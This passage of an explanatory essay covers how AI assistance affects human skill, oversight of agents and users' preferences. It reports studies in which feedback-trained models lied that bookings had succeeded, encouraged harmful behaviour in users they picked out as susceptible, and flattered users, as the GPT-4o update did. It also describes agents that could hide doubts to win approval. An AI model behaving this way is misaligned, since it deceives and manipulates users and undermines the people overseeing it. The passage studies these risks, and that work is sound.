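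Professional Go players improved as well. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used a Go program to rate 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The moves got better after programs had overtaken the best human players. Players also made previously unrecorded moves more often, and those moves got better too. Every professional gained access to the programs at about the same time, so there is no comparison group. But players compete without AI, so the improvement was in their unaided play.

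### What separates the cases

| | The person's part of the work | What the AI gave her | When researchers measured her alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish endoscopists | Searched the bowel, with AI on some days | A mark on the screen | On other days in the same months | Found adenomas less often |
| Norwegian endoscopists | Searched the bowel with AI | A mark on the screen | After the AI had gone | No clear change |
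| Developers who handed over the code | Copied the answer | Finished code | Immediately afterwards | Low quiz scores |
| Developers who asked for explanations | Worked out why the code did what it did | Code, explanations or both | Immediately afterwards | Higher quiz scores |
| Support agents | Chose and sent every reply | An example of what to write | During outages | More productive than before |
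| Go players | Played whole games alone | A rating of each move | In competition | Better moves |

People who still attempted the task generally did better, but attempting it wasn't enough. The endoscopists searched every bowel themselves, and the developers with the lowest scores still worked on their code but handed over the part that required judgement. The two at the top of the quiz table let the AI write the code but made sure they understood it. Keeping a skill therefore seems to depend less on how much of the task a person does than on whether she does the part she will later need to check.

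Feedback helped when it gave people something to reason about. A mark on the screen shows an endoscopist where to look, but she doesn't learn from it what she missed on a day without AI. Support agents saw a complete reply from the AI and soon learned how the customer reacted. Go programs show moves without explanations in words, but a player can enter her own move, compare it with the program's choice, and play out both until she sees why hers was worse. So an explanation may be less important than a chance to test one's own answer against the AI's.

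Measurement matters because work done with an AI can hide whether someone is learning. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of a programming contest website that doesn't enforce any limit on AI, and linked them to the entrants of two international competitions that ban AI and supervise people in person. The patterns are consistent with the competitions letting in programmers who practise with AI and keeping out those who use it instead of practising, even though both groups may produce the same work online. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) similarly argues that the records AI products collect show people using existing skills much more readily than forming new ones. Penda's fall in red alerts is hard to classify for the same reason.

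None of the studies that found gains in skill measured how well people catch the AI's mistakes. A support agent who solves more problems during an AI outage has learned what the AI does well, but may not have learned where it goes wrong. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), report that the most skilled agents followed the AI's suggestions more closely over time, although the suggestions slightly lowered the quality of their conversations. This suggests that even experts can miss the AI's mistakes.

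### Knowledge that only people have

AI advice can make a person more accurate but less useful to the AI. In *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021) used a mathematical model, experiments and a simulation to study "unique human knowledge", which is what people know and an AI doesn't. They found that AI advice made individuals more accurate on average, but it also made their answers more alike and reduced their unique knowledge. In the simulation, groups of people with AI performed far worse than groups without it.

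A group can become less accurate even when each member becomes more accurate, because people who make the same mistakes can't correct each other. Suppose eleven loan officers each judge 70 per cent of files correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. If they vote on every file, the majority is right 92 per cent of the time, because six or more are rarely wrong about the same file. Suppose all eleven then use the same AI and each is right 80 per cent of the time. In the extreme case, they all follow the AI and make the same mistakes, so the majority is also right only 80 per cent of the time. That is 12 points lower than before, although each officer has improved by 10 points.

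Most loan officers don't decide by vote, but a bank still depends on differences in how they judge loans. An officer who reviews a colleague's decision is useful only if she might see something the colleague missed. If both have learned from the same AI to overlook the same problem, her review adds almost nothing. Fügener and colleagues suggest giving people personalized advice, which did well in their tests for both individuals and groups.

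When people lose the skill to judge an AI that learns from them, the AI loses a source of new information. Dana could teach her AI about seasonal businesses because she knew something about them that it hadn't learned. If she comes to judge those businesses the way the AI does, her decisions will confirm its estimates and the next version will learn nothing new from them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise the same concern about the support agents. The company built its assistant from conversations that its best agents had held without one. If those agents now follow the assistant and contribute less of their own knowledge, later versions may be worse at solving new problems. The first people to notice the decline would have to be agents who could still solve those problems without the assistant.

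## How does control change as people hand over more work?

Dana handles about twenty loans a week, so she has time to read every file. A programmer working with an AI agent can't review everything as closely, because the agent may propose a hundred small actions in an afternoon, such as opening a file, changing a few lines or running a test. At first she might approve each one. Later she may set a goal, let the agent work, and step in only when something looks wrong. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, she has moved from level 5, where the computer waits for approval, to about level 7, where it acts and then informs her. She can still stop the agent, but she now has to notice problems herself.

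### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with AI agents, many of them in Claude Code, the agent from the Greenfields trial. Claude Code asks for permission before each action by default, but users can turn on automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience let it run without manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent.

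Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. In Anthropic's data, users with about 10 sessions interrupted 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced users about 9 per cent. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

People who trust an agent more also interrupt it more. According to Anthropic, someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one before it happens, so she rarely needs to interrupt. Once she turns on automatic approval, interrupting is her main way to object.

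This change of method could explain the whole increase. Suppose, using invented rates, that users interrupt 1 per cent of turns when they approve each action and 21 per cent when approval is automatic, however experienced they are. If automatic approval covers 20 per cent of turns, the overall rate is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 21 = 5 per cent. If it covers 40 per cent, the overall rate is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 21 = 9 per cent. These results match Anthropic's figures, although no user in the example has become more watchful.

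### Do they supervise better or check less?

Anthropic reads the figures as a sign of active monitoring, and argues that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, not approving every action. Its own staff seem to delegate with some care. In Anthropic's December 2025 study, most felt able to "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work. Engineers tended to hand over tasks that were boring, unimportant or easy to check.

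The less flattering reading is that people get used to the agent and stop checking what it does. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* stresses that experienced users give agents much more freedom but don't intervene much more often, leaving about 91 per cent of turns uninterrupted. Many interruptions also aren't corrections. Users stepped in to correct the agent or supply missing technical context in 32 per cent of cases. In 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14 per cent, the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves.

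People who approve each action may not have been checking much. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that people approve 93 per cent of permission requests. At that rate, someone who turns the requests off gives up only seven refusals in every 100. How much that matters depends on what those refusals would have stopped, which could be a typing error or the deletion of a database.

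The number of interventions doesn't show how control is changing unless we also know the number of mistakes. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, as judged by Claude. Anthropic presents both this fall and the rise in interruptions among experienced users as good news. Both could be, if staff had fewer mistakes to correct and experienced users caught more of them. To find out, researchers could plant known errors in the agent's work and compare how many new and experienced users catch.

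The comparison between new and experienced users has other problems. It covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so users who had reached 750 sessions when Anthropic published the figures in February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users probably differed from casual users from the start. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings push beginners towards approving each step. It also warns that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can run it and see whether it works. A loan officer can't test a decision this way, so she could get used to letting the agent run without learning when to stop it.

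### What is left to the person

Agents also ask for help. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask a question more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. When it stopped by itself, it offered a choice between approaches 35 per cent of the time. These questions involve the user again, but the agent decides when to ask and which approaches to offer. The analysts at Greenfields mostly took the option the agent favoured.

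In a later analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that people made most of the planning decisions and Claude made most of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. This division of labour is often sensible, but a person who sets only the goal may leave important choices to the agent, such as how to measure yield at Greenfields.

People were less involved in more complex work. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on the most complex. Claude classified the actions and sometimes labelled them as having human involvement when there was none, so both figures are upper limits.

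Anthropic advises governments not to require human approval of every action, because this would slow people down without necessarily making anything safer. The company benefits from this advice because it sells the agents, but the 93 per cent approval rate supports the advice. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how much autonomy an agent has, whatever its abilities. They could, for instance, require approval only for irreversible actions. Anthropic classed just 0.8 per cent of its customers' agents' actions as irreversible, so a person would have few to approve and might read them properly.

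### When people hand over their judgement

In an ordinary chat, an AI produces only text, and the user decides what to do with it. She has full control, but she may still let the AI do her thinking. Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reports that more than half of roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude involved delegating a consequential task. People can delegate a task without giving up their judgement. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues searched 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 for those in which users might have given it up.

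They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. A transcript seldom reveals what someone truly values, so they mostly measured the potential for each of these:

- Reality distortion potential: the AI could lead the user to believe something false. In a severe case, it confirms a delusion, such as a government plot against her.
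- Value judgement distortion potential: the user lets the AI decide what is right or wrong. In a severe case, she trusts only the AI's moral guidance.
- Action distortion potential: the user has the AI make decisions or write messages that ought to express her values. In a severe case, she does this in many parts of her life.

The definition of disempowerment partly overlaps with autonomy. It includes authenticity and adds accurate beliefs, but it counts a lost skill as disempowerment only if the person needs that skill to see the world accurately or to judge and act by her values. It also doesn't count deference as a harm in itself, since a patient who follows her doctor's advice may be doing exactly what she wants.

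Severe cases were rare. The most common, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues point out that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in some subjects. It appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and about 5 per cent of those about health or about society and culture.

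The rate in software development was below 1 per cent, but this is weak evidence about whether programmers keep control of their agents, because the researchers screened out purely technical conversations at the start and counted help with technical tasks as harmless. The Greenfields analysts would probably have scored low as well.

Sharma and colleagues found signs in 0.018 per cent of conversations that users had acted against their values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message written by the AI, then came back to say "it wasn't me". The researchers saw only one conversation at a time, so they missed anyone who regretted a message and never told the AI.

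The rates are rough and could be too high or too low. Claude did the rating, and more than 95 per cent of its ratings came within one level of a human's, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale. Errors also matter more when the thing being counted is rare. If Claude wrongly marked just one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05 per cent.

The researchers studied change over time in more than 500,000 interactions that users rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. People had begun to discuss more personal subjects with Claude, but the rate also rose within those subjects, so this can't be the whole explanation. New Claude models came out shortly before the sharpest rise, but the increase took several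 months, so a sudden effect from the models is less likely. Users may also have become more willing to reveal their troubles, or different people may have been leaving ratings. As the models improved, for example, fewer users would have had simple failures to complain about, so personal conversations would have made up more of the sample.

Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more thumbs up than average. Their ratings were also above average when they had apparently come to believe something false, but well below average when they had acted or judged against their own values. This makes sense because people who regret a message know something went wrong, while people with a false belief usually don't. A user's approval is therefore weak evidence that she has kept her own judgement. Sharma and colleagues also tested an automatic scoring model of the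 kind developers use to train AI assistants. Choosing the responses it scored highest did not much change how common disempowering answers were.

### Does supervising an agent make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine can do, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared she is for the rare case when she has to step in.

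They argue that the user of an AI agent has conflicting jobs from the start. She wants the agent to finish her task, but she is also supposed to look for reasons to stop it. The agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than she can read them, and keeps asking for permission. After enough requests, she approves them without paying attention, which is known as approval fatigue. She also takes shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues describe experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. As she follows the work less closely, she loses track of what the agent is doing and finds it harder to step in. Over time, she may also lose the skill to do the task herself. The evidence for a lasting loss is mixed, as the colonoscopy studies showed, but the rest of the argument depends only on her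 attention lapsing.

For a system that keeps learning, the most important step comes when developers train the agent on people's approvals. Suppose an agent can present the same plan in two ways. One lists three doubtful assumptions, and tired users approve it 70 per cent of the time. The other is a smooth summary that omits those assumptions, and users approve it 95 per cent of the time. An agent trained to win approval will learn to write the summary. Users then have even less to examine, so their approvals become even less informative. Mitchell and colleagues are right to call this feedback loop only potential, because they have evidence for its parts but not for the whole loop in a working product.

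They want developers to treat the user's attention as part of the design. An agent could ask her to write down her own view before it shows its recommendation, let her choose whether to see a recommendation at all, and ask at important moments what evidence would change her mind. It could also wait for her to check consequential actions before taking them. To save her attention for those checks, developers should define what the agent may do without asking, group related actions into one review, and let software check whatever doesn't require judgement. Employers should also help, for example by giving people regular practice without AI and not setting productivity targets that punish careful review.

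Mitchell and colleagues thus agree with Anthropic that endless approval requests are poor oversight. But Anthropic sees a user who steps back as ready to intervene, while Mitchell and colleagues expect her to become less and less able to. One warning sign they propose is a user disagreeing with the agent less often over time. Claude Code's users interrupted it more often as they gained experience, which looks like evidence against Mitchell and colleagues, unless the increase came only from turning off approvals, in which case it reveals little about anyone's attention.

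They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. That difference is real, but their evidence that people aren't adapting is weaker, since it relies partly on developers' own accounts of losing concentration and on a study of brain activity during essay writing. Their argument against the idea that training on users' preferences will fix the problem is stronger. If users give higher ratings to conversations that may weaken their judgement, their preferences can't be the only safeguard.

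### Research on AI itself

AI research is the most extreme case of handing over work, because it includes building the next AI. Many researchers hope for self-improvement, in which an AI does this work without people. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025) instead proposes "co-improvement", in which developers build AI that does research with people, so that each makes the other better at it. People and AI would work together to choose problems, design and run experiments, and work out why some failed.

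Weston and Foerster argue that collaboration would speed up research because people and AI are currently good at different things. AI can't yet do all of the research alone, and past breakthroughs took human researchers great effort and many dead ends. Researchers working with an AI that is good at collaboration should therefore reach the next breakthrough sooner than either could alone. Weston and Foerster admit that AI already helps with research, but mostly as a by-product of its general ability. They expect it to get much better at research collaboration if developers build tests and training data for that purpose, as it did at coding once developers made that a target.

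One safety argument for keeping people involved in every step is that they have more chances to change direction. An AI told to "solve AI" by itself might pursue a version of that goal that ignores what people need. Researchers working alongside it could notice this early and use the AI's help to find flaws in its design.

The two arguments support each other only while people add something. In the terms used for Dana and her AI, the pair is faster as long as synergy is positive. Suppose an AI makes 6 useful discoveries a month alone and 10 with a researcher. A sensible laboratory would keep the researcher. If a later AI could make 40 alone, but only 30 when it has to wait for her, keeping her would mean 10 fewer discoveries a month. Weston and Foerster themselves expect AI to overtake people in more and more areas, and they expect co-improvement to produce a system that can improve itself.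 Once AI does better without people, the case for keeping them would depend on safety alone.

Competition makes this harder. Sharma and colleagues describe an argument by Kulveit and colleagues that AI will outcompete people and push them out of important roles, and add that people will probably lose first to teams of people and AI. An AI laboratory that keeps a slow human step could fall behind a rival that removes it. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, who has worked at OpenAI and Anthropic and wrote on resigning from Anthropic that both "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Weston and Foerster acknowledge that the leading laboratories want self-improving AI and know the risks, but don't explain what would stop a laboratory from gaining an advantage by removing the human step.

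Competition rewards some human checking, which partly answers this objection. A laboratory also falls behind if it lets an AI use a month of computing time on a flawed experiment. But competition rewards checking for mistakes that cost the laboratory money much more than checking for mistakes that would harm everyone else.

### From under 1 per cent to 26 per cent

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and the estimate relied on ratings from Anthropic's own models.

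The figure is consistent with Weston and Foerster's expectation that AI would take on more of the work, though it doesn't measure what they care about most, which is whether the people are becoming better researchers. It does show that there may be little time to build the kind of AI they want. A laboratory that takes two years to develop good tests of research collaboration may find that people no longer lead most of the research.

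People may still choose what to work on. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, in a passage quoted on the blog skybrian, describes people spending most of their time setting direction, which is a single-digit percentage of the work, while Claude handles the rest. Each researcher then steers far more work than before. According to BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected*, the company says Claude hasn't yet shown it can choose which problems matter most. But it is getting better at smaller choices. Given research sessions up to the point where a person had taken a wrong turn, Claude Mythos Preview picked a better next step 64 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for an earlier model. The test used only cases in which the researchers had gone wrong, so it doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than they do.

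When people direct more work, they have less time to check each piece. Suppose a team completes 100 pieces of research a month, Claude leads 26 of them, and the team has 100 hours to review those 26, or almost four hours each. If the team's output triples while Claude's share and the review hours stay the same, Claude leads 78 pieces and the team has about an hour and a quarter for each. People still have the right to reject any result, but they have a third as much time to check it for problems.

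Anthropic says it expects its figures would shift if AI companies coordinated on the pace of development, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for. It therefore accepts that how much work people hand over depends partly on what its rivals do. Competition also limits what outsiders can check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems, could publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, describing the deletions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

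## Can an AI that learns from its user avoid steering the user?

Claude's users gave more thumbs up than average to conversations that might weaken their judgement. If developers train an AI on such ratings, it can earn approval by serving people better or by changing what they approve of. The second is called preference shift, a change in what the user wants caused by the system's own behaviour. It can happen without anyone intending it, because training strengthens whatever behaviour tends to bring high ratings, and developers can't tell from a rating whether the advice has improved or the user has changed.

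### Ten weeks of one-line verdicts

Suppose the AI at the loan desk can present its advice in two formats. Format A is a page of arguments for and against the loan, and format B is a one-line verdict. Dana rates the advice every week from 0 to 10. In January she gives A a 6 and B a 5, because she finds the verdict too thin. After three weeks of verdicts she is used to the speed, and from then on she gives B a 9, though she would still give A a 6. The AI has to choose one format and keep it for ten weeks.

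| Rule | Total for A | Total for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana's January preferences count for all ten weeks | 10 × 6 = 60 | 10 × 5 = 50 | A |
| Each week counts as she rates it at the time | 10 × 6 = 60 | 3 × 5 + 7 × 9 = 78 | B |
| Her preferences at the end count for all ten weeks | 10 × 6 = 60 | 10 × 9 = 90 | B |
| The AI may not change her preferences | 10 × 6 = 60 | Not allowed | A |

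An AI that maximizes the ratings it will receive chooses B. The longer it plans ahead, the more it gains from the shift. Both formats total 24 points over four weeks, and B is ahead from the fifth week.

Dana's ratings alone aren't enough to tell teaching from manipulation. When B gives verdicts, A looks like the right answer, because the verdicts have made her a less careful loan officer who is pleased with her tool. But suppose the formats were swapped, so that B is the page of arguments, which she finds tedious at first and later values. The numbers and the choices would stay the same, but the two rules that choose A would now keep her from something she would have been glad to learn.

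### A reward function that can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives this problem a general mathematical form. The usual model of an AI that learns by reward is a Markov decision process. At each step *t*, the world is in a state *s*, the AI takes an action *a*, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed reward function *R* scores the step. The AI looks for the policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected total reward.

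In their version, a dynamic reward Markov decision process, the score also depends on θ, the person's "cognitive state", which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change θ as well as the world:

(sₜ, θₜ, aₜ) → (sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁), with the step scored by R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

At the loan desk, θ has two values, one for Dana before the shift and one for Dana after it. The same verdict scores 5 under one and 9 under the other, so the instruction "maximize the total reward" is incomplete until someone specifies which θ to use for scoring. Carroll and colleagues call the process normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under every θ that the person could reach.

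They define a policy as influencing the person if her θ develops differently than it would have if the AI had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive to influence if every policy that is best under it influences her. They then compare eight objectives.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards making her easier to please |
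| Final reward | The person's at the end, for the whole period | Rewards any influence that leaves her satisfied |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Holds her to old preferences, and can still change her for the worse |
| Natural shifts reward | That of the person she would have become without the AI | Gives up on improving on that development, and can still influence her |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, if she develops as she would have without the AI | Forbids helpful influence, and often permits only inaction |
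| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Allows influence that works at once, and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that somebody has declared correct | Somebody has to choose it, and the AI can still push her away from it |
| ParetoUD | That of every version of her, each of which must do at least as well as under inaction | Often permits only inaction |

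Two of their examples show why the obvious objectives fail. In one, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, so the AI loses 100 points for showing him the first one. But seeing it makes him a believer, and the AI then gains 100 points for each one it shows him. If the AI maximizes real-time reward, which scores each step by what Bob wants at that moment, converting him gives it a positive total from the third step. Recommender systems that maximize clicks over time have a similar objective, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) also describes these systems' incentive to move users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

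Having an AI serve the user's initial preferences removes its incentive to change them, but it can still change them as a side effect of satisfying them. Suppose Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes one. He then hates the life, but the AI keeps him in it because his earlier self would have approved.

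Changing how far ahead the AI plans doesn't solve the problem either. Carroll and colleagues consider cases where a person can shift from one cognitive state to another but not back. They prove that if the average long-run reward after the shift is higher than the best average without it, real-time reward favours the shift whenever the AI plans far enough ahead. Dana's 9 against 6 has the same structure. An AI that plans only one step ahead has no reason to sacrifice immediate reward to change her, but it may choose clickbait to win a click today because it ignores the later loss of trust that a longer plan would take into account.

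Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, permits influence only if every version of the person does at least as well as she would under inaction. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that can't be improved for one version without making another worse off. They worry that this is too cautious, but at the loan desk it could also be too permissive. If Dana would rate ten weeks without advice at 40, both before and after the shift, both formats pass, because even January's Dana gives the verdicts 50. If she would rate those weeks at 55, B fails, even when B is the helpful page of arguments.

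Carroll and colleagues find no neat solution even when they assume that the AI knows everyone's preferences and how those preferences change. They remain cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves. That optimism is more reasonable for an AI at a loan desk than for a general chatbot, since a bank can specify much of what a competent loan officer should notice.

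### From simulated users to ChatGPT

In 2024, researchers did not yet know whether ordinary training would produce such strategies. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. They repeated the cycle of conversations, ratings and retraining until the ratings stopped rising.

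Harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles. In one setting, the model had to book tickets, but the booking tool failed and users couldn't see the error. They disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another, it acted as a therapist to users who wanted approval for things like drug use, and it learned to encourage them.

Few real people would reward a therapist for that, so the researchers also made only some simulated users susceptible, using descriptions that implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them. It encouraged them and behaved properly with everyone else. In a bank with 60 loan officers, 2 per cent is about one person, and the average rating would not reveal how the model was treating her.

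The remedies worked only partly. Adding examples of safe behaviour, which made up as much as three-quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting. It did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, so a developer who relied on those scores would have been falsely reassured. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking setting, however, the model stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

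Williams and colleagues designed the simulated feedback to be exploitable, and they call one of their four settings unrealistic. Their experiments therefore show what training on exploitable feedback can do, but they do not measure how often real people give such feedback.

A milder version soon reached real users. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. Such excessive agreement or flattery is usually called sycophancy. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

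Before the release, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But the users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI went ahead because of their approval. It began to withdraw the update four days after the release started. Users' approval had been part of both the training and the test of its results, so the test was poorly suited to catching the problem. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

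### Sycophancy since then

An AI that agrees with people can please them and change them at the same time. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. In the most realistic of their three experiments, which had 2,405 participants in total, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI. After eight exchanges, those with the sycophantic AI rated themselves about 25 per cent more in the right and were about 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship than those with the non-sycophantic AI.

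Participants also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more inclined to use it again. They rated its answers higher, by about 9 per cent in the 2025 preprint of the same paper. An AI trained on those ratings would be rewarded for making people less willing to apologise. The experiments didn't include that training. They measured people's intentions straight after one conversation, so they didn't test whether the change lasts.

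Human ratings don't seem to explain all sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) separates agreement that the facts justify from agreement that they don't. In three collections of human ratings, people preferred the more agreeable answer to the less agreeable one only slightly more often, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. These margins were often largest where the user was right.

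But the margin depended heavily on who was rating. For moral or interpersonal claims that were wrong, it was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on answers to their own questions, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which collects ratings from paid or recruited raters in five countries to study differences in values. When Dana rates her own AI, she is more like a Chatbot Arena voter.

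An AI's knowledge of its user had a larger effect than the training rules tested. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching profile of the user directly before a question, unjustified agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. They used invented users and questions designed to provoke sycophancy, so the figure doesn't estimate the increase in everyday use.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) found that, with real users, stored profiles raised agreement by 45 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 per cent for GPT 4.1 Mini, but not significantly for GPT 5.1. Remembering a user therefore doesn't have to make a model sycophantic. How a system remembers also matters. In *Recalling Too Well* (2026), models given extracted memories were sycophantic 2.4 times as often on science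 questions as models given the plain chat history, and about 1.5 times as often on moral questions.

*PersistBench* (2026) identifies strong beliefs, preferences tied to the user's identity, and claims to expertise as three features of a stored profile that trigger this. A loan officer's profile could easily contain all three. If the AI has stored that Dana is a senior officer who distrusts restaurants, it may give her a more pessimistic assessment of a restaurant than it gives Omar. She would take this as independent confirmation of her opinion. Such an AI helps keep her views as they were, much like the objective that serves a person's initial preferences.

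### Small biases that grow

A feedback loop between people and AI can distort judgement even when the AI isn't rewarded for winning approval. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 participants. In the main experiment, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each set was more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "sad" 53 per cent of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers labelled sets "sad" 65 per cent of the time.

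Another 50 people then judged new sets. Each time, they answered, saw the classifier's answer, and could change their own. Before they used the classifier, they had answered "sad" 50 per cent of the time. In the last of six blocks with it, 61 per cent of their first answers were "sad".

The classifier exaggerated the bias because people's answers were noisy. When the researchers trained it on correct answers with a bias of 3 points added, its bias was also 3 points. When they trained it on random answers, 53 per cent of them "sad", it answered "sad" every time. If the pictures don't help predict the answer, always choosing the more common one is the most accurate strategy. Loan files are noisy too, since similar firms may repay or default. Dana's slight tendency to refuse restaurants could become a strong one in an AI that learns from Dana's decisions, especially where the files contain little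 that helps predict repayment.

People working without an AI had been losing their bias. In the first group, "sad" answers fell from 57 per cent in the first block to 52 per cent in the rest. The classifier learned from all of that group's answers together, so it passed on to the next group a bias that practice was reducing.

When people saw another person's answers instead of the classifier's, their bias didn't grow. People changed their answer in 11 per cent of disagreements with a person and 33 per cent of disagreements with the AI. When the researchers presented the AI as a person, the bias still grew, but only to 55 per cent. The bias therefore grew both because the AI's answers were more biased and because people respect AI.

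An accurate AI improved people's judgement in the same way. In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going right. After they worked with a program that was always correct, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. With a program that overstated the percentage by about 25 points, their own tendency to overestimate rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points. They gave each estimate before seeing the program's, so they had learned from it rather than just copied it. Relative to the size of each effect, the two programs changed people's judgements equally, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

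The effect also appears outside artificial tasks. In one experiment, people saw pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85 per cent of which showed White men. Afterwards, they picked a White man as the most likely financial manager 38 per cent of the time, up from 32 per cent. People who saw abstract patterns instead showed no such rise.

Glickman and Sharot describe a snowball effect, but they observed only one turn of the loop, from people to AI and back to people. They didn't retrain the classifier on responses from the people it had biased, and they don't know how long the bias lasts. If a second turn worked like the first, the bias would grow further. But regular feedback on the correct answers could stop it, and participants in the face experiment got none.

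### Limiting the feedback

The bank could refuse to reward its AI for Dana's approval. It could train the default estimate on repayments, since Dana's liking the advice doesn't make a bakery more likely to repay. It could choose the format by planting errors in test files and counting how many she catches. She would probably catch fewer with the one-line verdict, whether or not she liked it. The bank would then be using what Carroll and colleagues call a privileged reward, because it would decide what a good loan officer is. Setting that standard is easier to defend for spotting errors than for deciding how much risk to take to keep a village shop open.

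Another limit concerns what the AI may adapt to each user. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) proposes that it may adapt style and format freely, needs safeguards on questions of value, and must give everyone the same facts. A bank can easily check the last rule by running the same file under Dana's profile and Omar's and comparing the estimates. Adapting format freely still carries a risk, because format can change how carefully a user reads, as it did with Dana's page of arguments and one-line verdict.

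### Comparing with an uninfluenced user

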